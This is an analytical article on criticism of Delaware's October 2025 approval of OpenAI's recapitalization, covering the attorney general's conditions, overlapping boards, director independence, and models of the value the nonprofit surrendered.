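# Criticism of Delaware's October 2025 Approval of OpenAI's Recapitalization

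## What Delaware approved and what its critics compare it with

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, incorporated in Delaware as a nonprofit corporation named OpenAI, Inc. Its purpose ("the mission") is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the charity created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. On 28 October 2025 it replaced that subsidiary with a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, in a transaction OpenAI called its recapitalization, and the charity became the OpenAI Foundation. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit.

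Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent a year examining the plan and could have sued to stop it. Instead, on the day of the deal, she published a Statement of No Objection with a list of conditions. Former employees, lawyers, advocacy groups and commentators found the conditions too weak. They argued that the nonprofit's control had become nominal, that the charity received too little for what it gave up, and that the safety commitments would be hard to enforce.

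### Why a Delaware charity answers to the attorney general

Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company. A charity has beneficiaries instead of shareholders, and when those beneficiaries are the public at large, Delaware's attorney general acts for them. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which arose from a family dispute over a charitable foundation. The attorney general also challenged the foundation's sale of stock in Alleghany, a company in which all four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of shares. The court held that the attorney general "holds the power and bears the duty" of bringing such conflicted deals before a judge if no independent committee has approved them and the attorney general thinks they harm the charity.

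In that case, the attorney general objected that the rule left beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The judges replied that Delaware law put the burden on that official anyway, and that even a complete ban on conflicted deals would need an official willing to enforce it. In OpenAI's case, an unusually large group depends on the attorney general, because Jennings's office describes the beneficiaries she represents as "all of humanity".

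Jennings's statement of no objection means that she decided not to sue. Because she is not a judge, it is not a ruling that the deal is lawful. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was already suing the organisation, relied on that distinction. His lawyer Marc Toberoff said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Delaware's judges reach their own conclusions in charity cases. In *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, Magistrate Wright (2026) restated the attorney general's duty to protect beneficiaries but recommended denying a widow's petition on an independent reading of the statute. Jennings had opposed only the date of the widow's appointment as director.

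Still, the decision not to sue has legal weight. Under *Oberly*, an attorney general who does not challenge a conflicted deal "would effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries". Jennings therefore gave up the public's clearest way to contest the transaction, for as long as OpenAI meets her conditions. Garrison Lovely's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (Obsolete, 2025) reports that both Delaware and California made their non-objection depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

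### The review and the conditions

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit PBC. That December OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January that Jennings had disclosed her investigation in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would instead keep control of the new company. Jennings credited the change to "engagement and prompting" by her office and by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. She spent the following months reviewing the revised plan with outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company.

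Jennings named three aims in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The safety mission should have primacy, undiluted by the company's financial interests. The nonprofit should keep control of the company. And the nonprofit should get fair treatment, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. The main conditions follow those aims:

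- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and carries it out by the principles of the OpenAI Charter, an older public statement of commitments.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model.
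- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.
- The company gives the nonprofit access to its research, intellectual property, models and employees.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, counting the chair, must not serve on the company's board.
- OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

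The full Statement of No Objection contains more than the press release. Paragraph 13 calls for a majority of independent directors on the company's board, and paragraph 15 calls for public reports, at least once a year, on progress toward the mission. Later paragraphs provide for regular meetings with the attorney general's office, 21 days' notice of transactions that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and outside experts, paid by OpenAI, to examine those transactions. They also provide for annual training for directors who sit on both boards.

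California's terms are close to Delaware's but take the form of a contract. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains 21 numbered representations by OpenAI, including a promise to keep both headquarters in the state. Bonta agreed not to object to the deal, relying on the information OpenAI had given him and on the deal's being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

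### The critics and their three points of comparison

The most detailed critique comes from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and several public-interest lawyers helped run. *An Open Letter* (2025), which the campaign published in April, asked both attorneys general to stop the earlier plan. Fortune counted more than 30 experts supporting it, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. After the deal closed, the campaign called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal.

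Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejected the deal. Its co-president Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since he saw no sign that the charity had ever made the business follow its values. The group had earlier urged both attorneys general to reject a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit. It wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its assets put to charitable use. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits and other civic groups, was less critical. It praised Bonta's work but remained concerned about the result. Lovely saw modest gains in governance and an enormous financial loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similarly mixed conclusion in harsher words, in a post titled *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025).

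These critics mostly agree on the facts. Much of their disagreement comes from comparing the approved structure with three different alternatives.

From 2019 to 2025 the nonprofit's board managed the for-profit subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

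The December 2024 plan would have ended most of this. A PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold a minority of the PBC's shares and hire staff for charitable work in "health care, education, and science", a list that did not include AI safety.

The October 2025 outcome falls between the two. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares all three arrangements, and the table below summarizes its findings. The stop-and-assist commitment in the sixth row is OpenAI's promise in the Charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The warrant in the last row is a right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold.

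| | Capped-profit structure, 2019–2025 | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | For safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit control | Yes, at management level | No | Over safety and security decisions, and through the choice of directors |
| Attorney general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit's control | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the conditions |
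| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | No by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |

The outcome looks like a victory for the attorneys general compared with the middle column, but it is a retreat in most rows compared with the left-hand column, and in the case of AGI the nonprofit lost a right altogether. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview, Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote the statement, thought it easy to call the deal great compared with the December plan, harder to call it great compared with the status quo, and easy to call it "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". He also wondered whether OpenAI had made an extreme opening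 offer so that everyone would measure the result against it, but said he did not know.

Mowshowitz expressed the same suspicion by comparing the deal to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money, you talk him down to half, and someone then says the exchange "recapitalized you". He accepted that the final terms were a big win relative to the first plan, but he objected to treating that plan as the starting point. Still, he wrote that whether the deal counts as good "depends on your baseline", and he was "reasonably happy" with the provisions on control, given the decision to convert at all.

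The mugging comparison is right about what the charity was entitled to. The charity already held its rights under the 2019 structure, whereas the December plan was only a proposal, so OpenAI gave up nothing it owned by dropping it. The comparison is less persuasive about how much control the nonprofit had in practice, because the left-hand column of the table lists powers on paper. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the combined OpenAI enterprises had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. If so, part of what the nonprofit surrendered in 2025 had already stopped working. Whitmer granted that there was "at least a non-crazy argument" for preferring the new arrangement even to the old one, because a year earlier it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were paying attention to OpenAI, and now they had written terms to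 enforce.

### Did Delaware apply the right test?

Some critics argue that Jennings should never have gotten as far as bargaining over conditions. Lovely writes that the legal experts he interviewed over a year repeatedly said the law allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI showed that it would advance the mission better than the status quo. If that is the law, improving on a worse proposal is not enough. In its April letter, Not For Private Gain had similarly asked whether the restructuring "advances or threatens OpenAI's charitable purpose". In November the campaign concluded that the final version "plainly does not advance" that purpose.

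*Oberly* gives this argument some support, though less than Lovely's wording implies. The Delaware Supreme Court said that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that any action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals exceeds their powers. But the same passage bars courts from second-guessing the wisdom of facially valid decisions by a charity's directors, and it does not require directors to prove that a change is better than the existing arrangement. The attorney general in *Oberly* had asked the court to apply the stricter law of trusts, which virtually prohibits self-dealing. The court refused because the founder had chosen to set up a corporation, as OpenAI's founders also did.

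A tougher standard applies when directors have a personal interest in the deal and no independent body has approved it. The directors must then prove the deal's "entire fairness", meaning that both the price and their own dealings were fair. This standard would help a critic who could show that OpenAI's board had a conflict of interest. But it concerns fairness to the charity, and a deal can be fair without being the best available way to serve the mission. In *Oberly*, the directors had ties to both sides, and the court upheld the sale.

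The better legal argument is therefore the one in the April letter, that giving up control over how AGI is developed and governed is a palpable threat to OpenAI's purpose. The signatories were opposing a plan that would have removed the nonprofit's control entirely. The argument is harder to make against the final terms, since the nonprofit kept the power to choose directors and to halt releases. It still has some force because the nonprofit no longer manages the business and has no special right to govern AGI.

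Jennings's published reasons fit the *Oberly* standard better than Lovely's. Her first two aims, protecting the mission from dilution and keeping the nonprofit in control, guard against a threat to the charity's purpose. Her third, fair treatment, matches the rule on conflicted deals, and Whitmer noted that Jennings's statement tied her position to financial advice that the economics were fair to the nonprofit. In her press release, Jennings contrasts the deal with OpenAI's first proposal and states no finding that the new structure will serve the mission better than the one it replaced.

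Such a finding would have depended on whether OpenAI needed the change to raise money. OpenAI said it did. In a letter to Bonta that Lovely first reported, the company wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, replied that a cap of 100 times the capital invested "does not really constrain" fundraising. Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might have to be exempt from the cap, but did not think this justified lifting it for past investors too. Whitmer had seen no sign of OpenAI struggling to attract money or talent under the old structure, and thought outsiders lacked the data to settle the question. Jennings was far better placed to answer it, because she could demand OpenAI's internal documents and had a bank to advise her, but her press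 release does not address it.

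## Does the nonprofit still control the company?

When the deal closed, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, wrote that "the nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit". Robert Weissman replied that this control was illusory. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports both statements. The two men partly meant different things by "control", which can mean managing the business, choosing and dismissing the directors who manage it, or actually using such powers to change what the business does.

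The old structure gave the nonprofit more power than the new one does, but the board's boldest use of that power was soon reversed. Until October 2025 the nonprofit's board managed the business itself, under an operating agreement that put the mission first, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a May 2025 letter. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman came back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls the episode as a reason to ask who can say no to an AI company.

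### Appointing and removing directors

Since the recapitalization, the nonprofit's main power over the company has come from Class N stock, which only the nonprofit holds. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice, the nonprofit's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as the nonprofit keeps those shares. The board can also remove directors, but the word "sole" does not apply to removal in either the agreement or the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement.

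Shareholders other than the nonprofit can also vote to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation, which sets out shareholders' rights, allows a two-thirds vote of the shareholders to remove a director, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. Some accounts leave this out. For example, Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete that the nonprofit would have "sole authority to appoint and remove directors". *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, also describes the nonprofit's authority over both as exclusive.

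Shareholders can remove directors, but the nonprofit chooses the replacements. On a board of nine, its size in late 2026, shareholders could remove three directors in a year. Investors therefore cannot use this rule to install their own majority, but they could use it to remove a director they think cares too much about the mission. Not For Private Gain objected to the rule for that reason.

The other shareholders would need broad agreement to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes. Suppose every share carries one vote and removal takes two-thirds of all shares. If the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. If the nonprofit's stake fell to 20%, they would need about 83%. Microsoft held roughly 27% when the deal closed, so on these assumptions no removal the nonprofit opposed could have succeeded without Microsoft's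 support.

The real figures depend on how many votes each class of share carries. The certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by a company that helps businesses incorporate. Under California's memorandum, the company needs the nonprofit's approval to create new stock that votes on directors, except when it issues Class B common stock to pay for an acquisition. The exception implies that Class B shares carry some vote on directors, in which case a large acquisition could shrink the nonprofit's share of the vote without its consent.

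### The same people on both boards

Critics who call the control nominal mostly accept these rules but object to the people who would have to use them. When the deal closed, the two boards had the same members except Zico Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's. A nonprofit board that wanted to discipline the company's board would mostly be voting on its own members. Page Hedley told Obsolete that this overlap significantly undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors.

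Hedley's fuller version, in the November statement he wrote with Tyler Whitmer and others, is about divided loyalty. These people owe their duties to the mission and the public as directors of the nonprofit, but as directors of the company they must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. Hedley and his co-writers thought that even well-informed directors acting in good faith would struggle to keep the two roles apart. If the directors ended up loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". Hedley and his co-writers did not accuse any director of bad faith, and their argument would fail if the dual directors turned out to be good at switching roles.

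Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap less serious than Hedley did, because the nonprofit's directors still owe a fiduciary duty to the mission, and the attorneys general can enforce it. Not For Private Gain agreed that, in principle, an attorney general could step in if the directors appointed people who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. But such a case would be hard to win, because judges defer to facially valid decisions under *Oberly*, and a decision to leave a colleague in place will usually look valid. Enforcement would work better against a flagrant breach, or a deal in which the directors had a personal stake, than against directors who quietly deferred for years.

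Under California's terms, the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train the dual directors each year on the duties they owe to each board. The compliance officer is an odd choice for this role, since the training is partly meant to teach directors when to act against the company's wishes. Not For Private Gain (2026), in its review of the first year, asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. Separate legal advice would probably help a dual director more than annual training, because the lawyer could advise on conflicts as they came up.

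The overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's board did not shrink for most of the first year. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board alone. OpenAI had until October to appoint a second nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard critics published in October 2026, calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and describes its timing, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, as closer to public relations than to good governance.

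The complaint about timing is weak, because OpenAI met the deadline and Christiano has the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for. California's wording contains a minor ambiguity that the scorecard doesn't discuss. It calls for one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's version doesn't include the word "current", and Christiano plainly satisfies it.

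The critics' objection about board numbers is harder to answer. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors now also sit on the company's board. Removing anyone takes a simple majority of six votes, so Christiano and Kolter, the other two directors, would need four of those nine to join them. The two can still ask questions, put objections on record and give an attorney general something to investigate, but they cannot carry a vote by themselves. The conditions require two directors who are not on the company's board, which is four short of a majority on an 11-member board.

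### Who counts as independent

The requirement that a majority of the company's directors be independent may not make up for the overlap. Under California's memorandum, an independent director must not be an employee or manager of the company, and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Outsiders can easily check the first condition, but the company's own board decides whether a director meets the second.

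In September 2026, just before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. All six also sit on the company's board.

| Director | Tie listed by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
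| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Leads Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Leads the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

The result depends almost entirely on who applies the second test. If only employment counts, eight of the company's nine directors are independent, since Altman is the only employee. If every tie in the table counts, only three are: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Lovely did a similar count at the time of the deal and found that four of the then eight directors plausibly failed the test. By this measure, the board became less independent during its first year, because both directors who joined in July lead companies that buy from OpenAI.

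These ties create different incentives. Someone who owns part of a supplier gains when OpenAI spends more with it, while a bank chief whose staff use ChatGPT gains nothing directly when OpenAI's share price rises, though he may want new products to keep coming. *OpenAI Report Card* concentrates on the suppliers and cites documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit. It lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the California agreement. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held personal shares in Cerebras. It also lists Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that OpenAI was in talks to buy power from.

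The scorecard calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings are good reason to ask whether it is, but they don't prove it. A company can properly do business with a director's firm if people without a stake examine and approve the terms, so the important facts are who approved the Cerebras contract and whether Altman and D'Angelo stepped aside. These facts matter more because the company's board is left to judge independence itself, without an outside check that might have caught a bad decision.

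### Has the nonprofit ever restrained the business?

Weissman's argument is about what divided directors have already done, while Hedley's is about what they might do. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, Weissman wrote that since November 2023 there had been "no evidence whatsoever" of the nonprofit exerting control, and only evidence of the reverse. His examples were the rushed launch of the Sora 2 video generator and OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would produce erotica.

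Neither example proves that the nonprofit's board objected and lost, since the directors may have approved of both products. Later evidence also went against the claim as Weissman put it. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for delays to models. But that testimony concerns safety, where the nonprofit kept its strongest powers, and doesn't show whether the nonprofit has ever overruled the company on a commercial matter.

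Other evidence from the same trial helps Weissman more. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofit governance, Piedmont Exedra reported. According to Schizer's analysis, summarized in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), the October 2025 bylaws require a vote of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to fire the chief executive. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it.

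With eight non-employee directors on the company's board, six would have to vote to dismiss Altman, so three could block it. The nonprofit could get around this rule by replacing the company's directors with people willing to fire him, but that would take six votes on the nonprofit's board, at least four of them from directors who sit on both boards. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 could do so directly. The attorneys general bargained over who appoints the directors but left this change alone, and California's memorandum has no rule on dismissing the chief executive.

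The voting threshold is probably the clearest example of a power that moved from the nonprofit to the company. Musk hired Schizer, and the court ruled for OpenAI, as Good Morning America's *Court rules in favor of OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported, but the threshold is in the bylaws regardless of who won.

Taylor's testimony has also worried critics. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. The question was about research staff, so his answer may mean less than that, but it is an uncomfortable description from the chair of the nonprofit's board. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy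 Olson (2026) wrote that the board's new members were pressing the company harder for investor returns and that another dramatic firing was unlikely.

### Protection for management and the case for dissolution

Weissman goes further than Hedley, arguing that unused control is harmful because it shields the company's managers from everyone else. Ordinary shareholders rank below the nonprofit, and he expects the nonprofit not to use its power and to vote its shares with management. Before the approval, in Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake*, he had compared the plan to a dual-class share structure, in which insiders hold special shares that let them outvote other investors.

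In a note to its November statement, Not For Private Gain similarly argued that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the company, their power to hire and fire would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

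Not For Private Gain fears that investors could use the removal rule to drive out a director who puts the mission first, while Weissman fears that they could never use it against bad managers. The 90% threshold is relevant to both concerns because it protects any director the nonprofit supports, good or bad. Whether that protection serves the public depends on whether the nonprofit's board judges the company's directors independently, which is why the overlap between the two boards matters.

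Weissman proposed that the attorneys general dissolve the nonprofit and give new charities its resources, including both the $130 billion shareholding and the value of the controlling interest. He had earlier asked them to at least send the company's payment to new, independent charities if they would not dissolve the nonprofit.

If the nonprofit were dissolved, new charities with their own boards could give money away without considering OpenAI's interests. But the power to appoint the company's directors lasts only while the nonprofit holds its Class N stock. If dissolution turned that stock into cash, no charity would choose the directors. If a new charity with a separate board received the stock itself, the overlap between the boards would disappear, and the control might become real for the first time since 2023. Weissman refers to the "value" of the controlling interest, which leaves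 it unclear which outcome he had in mind. Replacing four dual directors with four more people who sit only on the nonprofit's board would bring much of the same benefit without dissolving the nonprofit.

### What a public offering would change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. In July, Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had argued in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that buyers of the stock might not understand what they were getting. They pointed out that the nonprofit's Class N stock is separate from its 26% stake, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. They wanted the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed the risks.

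They treat the nonprofit's control as real enough to cost investors money. This sounds opposed to Weissman's view, but the two are compatible if the nonprofit has valid legal power that it does not use. Investors who buy shares expecting that power to stay unused have a great deal to lose if a more independent board or an attorney general revives it. Clear disclosure before the sale would therefore also help the nonprofit, because shareholders could not later complain that its powers surprised them.

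Bracy and Aguilar are right about appointments, but selling the 26% would still weaken the nonprofit. The other shareholders now need 90% of their shares to remove a director, and they would need only two-thirds if the nonprofit sold its stake. The nonprofit may already have lost some of this protection. Not For Private Gain estimates that the nonprofit's stake would be about 22.3% if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. The other shareholders would then need about 86% of their shares to remove a director, again assuming one vote per share. Selling new shares to the public would lower that threshold further.

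A stock market listing does not by itself cancel the Class N rights. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval for changes to its certificate that would single out and harm those rights, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that they will remain in force after the offering. The nonprofit could still give them up voluntarily. California's memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock to the nonprofit's board, where dual directors hold nine of the 11 seats. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consented to a change of control, but the memorandum gives California no veto. Bonta or his successor would have to go to court to stop a change that the nonprofit supported.

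## Was the charity paid enough for what it gave up?

In November 2024, Bret Taylor told Fortune (2024) that any restructuring would give the nonprofit "full value for its current stake" in the business. On the day the deal closed, Taylor (2025) valued the nonprofit's new shares at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* and called the nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever. Critics accept the $130 billion figure but argue that the nonprofit's old rights were worth far more.

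Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit held about 2% of the equity, according to 2023 press reports, and had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. The highest caps were 100 times the original investment, so an early investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. In October 2025, the nonprofit exchanged these rights, along with part of its control, for 26% of the company and a warrant.

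The right to profits above the caps was worth nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, in which case the nonprofit would have received most of the money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once wrote that if OpenAI succeeds, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". The nonprofit's 26% stake has some value even if OpenAI does only moderately well, but it is limited to about a quarter of the company however large the profits are. The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely enormous profits are.

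The nonprofit's final stake of 26% was close to the first figure reported, though a lower one was reported in between. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* cites an October 2024 report that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. A January 2025 report put the stake at about $30 billion, or roughly 9–19% of the company, and the final 26% looked like a large improvement by comparison. Most of the rise from $37.5 billion to $130 billion came from OpenAI's valuation, which more than tripled.

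### Estimates of the loss

Mowshowitz, who called the deal a theft, estimated that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and thought there was a plausible case for over $500 billion. These figures cover only lost profits, because he assumed for the estimate that the nonprofit kept as much control as before. He started from Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the profit caps let investors keep about $272 billion in total, and OpenAI's hope of going public at $1 trillion. He left the full calculation to others.

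The Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote that the public had surrendered "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". It said OpenAI was possibly "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history".

Lovely gave the largest numbers, using work by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Korinek had estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Using Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, Lovely put the company's value at $30.9 trillion. At that value, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of the total under the old caps, and the nonprofit most of the rest. Mowshowitz called this calculation "deeply silly" as a basis for valuation, partly because it ignores diminishing returns to profits. But he agreed with Lovely that most of the money OpenAI might make would come from scenarios where its profits exceed $1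 trillion.

The nonprofit's board approved the deal unanimously, so the Midas Project's description of it as a voluntary transfer is more accurate than "theft." But directors can still breach their duties to a charity by voluntarily selling its assets for too little, so the size of any shortfall matters.

### A simple model of the old and new terms

A simple model shows what these estimates depend on. Suppose that under the old terms, investors would get the first $272 billion of the company's value and the nonprofit would get the rest. Under the new terms, the nonprofit gets 26% of the value, ignoring the warrant. The last column of the table shows how much the deal must have raised the company's value for the nonprofit to get as much as it would have under the old terms.

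| Company's value after the deal | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms | Rise in value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion | None |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion | None |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion | 24% |
| $852 billion | $580 billion | $222 billion | 73% |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion | 88% |

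The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is worth less than about $368 billion and worse if it is worth more. At $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation when the deal closed, the nonprofit loses $98 billion, well below Mowshowitz's lower figure. The loss reaches $250 billion if the company is worth about $705 billion, and $500 billion if it is worth slightly more than $1 trillion.

Mowshowitz's figures are easier to defend if the $500 billion is an average of very different possible outcomes. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worth $1 trillion or nothing. The new terms would still be worth $130 billion on average. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would get $728 billion if OpenAI succeeded and nothing if it failed, for an average of $364 billion, so the loss would be $234 billion. The more OpenAI's value depends on a small chance of a huge success, the more the nonprofit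 gave up.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Later investors' caps.** Each funding round under the old structure added claims that came ahead of the nonprofit's. A cap of only four times the investment on $25 billion of new money would add $100 billion, enough to erase the loss at a certain value of $500 billion. At $1 trillion, the caps would have to total $740 billion to do the same. Mowshowitz himself thought Levine's figure too low.
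- **The difference between profits and valuation.** The caps limited dollars paid out over many years, while a valuation is what investors think all future profits are worth today. Investors' $272 billion would therefore be worth less than that in today's money, which would make the nonprofit's old share larger than the table shows.
- **The value of control.** The table counts only money.

OpenAI could settle the first point by publishing the caps, but it hasn't. Not For Private Gain wrote that outsiders cannot fully assess the exchange without the caps and the terms of the warrant.

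Some evidence suggests that the nonprofit's share of profits was smaller than critics believe. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that OpenAI told the tax authorities the nonprofit had no "controlled entities". Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA Law's program on nonprofits, thought this probably meant that the nonprofit was entitled to no more than 50% of future profits. At a $500 billion valuation, half would be $250 billion, still almost twice what the nonprofit received. But when Chan Loui drew this conclusion, OpenAI was worth only $157 billion, less than Levine's estimate of the caps. The nonprofit's share could have been small at that valuation and still have risen above 50% once the company was worth much more.

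### Is the company worth more without the caps?

Defenders of the deal can reply that 26% of a more valuable company may be worth more than a larger share of one constrained by nonprofit governance. An anonymous contributor to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* gives an invented example. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under nonprofit governance and would be worth $100 billion without it. If the nonprofit trades the whole company for a 40% stake in the company freed from that governance, it has $40 billion instead of $30 billion, and the new owners gain too.

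For OpenAI, this reply is plausible if the company is worth $500 billion and much weaker if it is worth $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit's 26% is worth $260 billion. Under the old terms, it would have received the same amount from a company worth $532 billion. The nonprofit therefore comes out ahead only if the deal raised the company's value by more than about 88%. At $500 billion, a rise of 24% would have been enough. For comparison, Lovely wrote that buyers who want control of a company usually pay 20–30% more for it, and occasionally as much as 70%.

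The rise also has to come from additional profits for the company as a whole. Lifting the profit cap makes investors' shares more valuable even if the company's total profits stay the same, because investors get money that would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI's total value rises only if the new structure lets it raise more money, raise it on better terms or run the business more profitably. Mowshowitz first assumed that the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's old profit share, but later corrected himself.

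Another reply is that investors had already assumed the conversion would happen, so the $500 billion price is weak evidence of what OpenAI was worth with caps. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could demand it back with 9% interest if OpenAI did not convert within two years. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that every investment since Altman's firing had depended on OpenAI becoming a normal company, and that without that prospect all of OpenAI would be worth less than the 26% stake.

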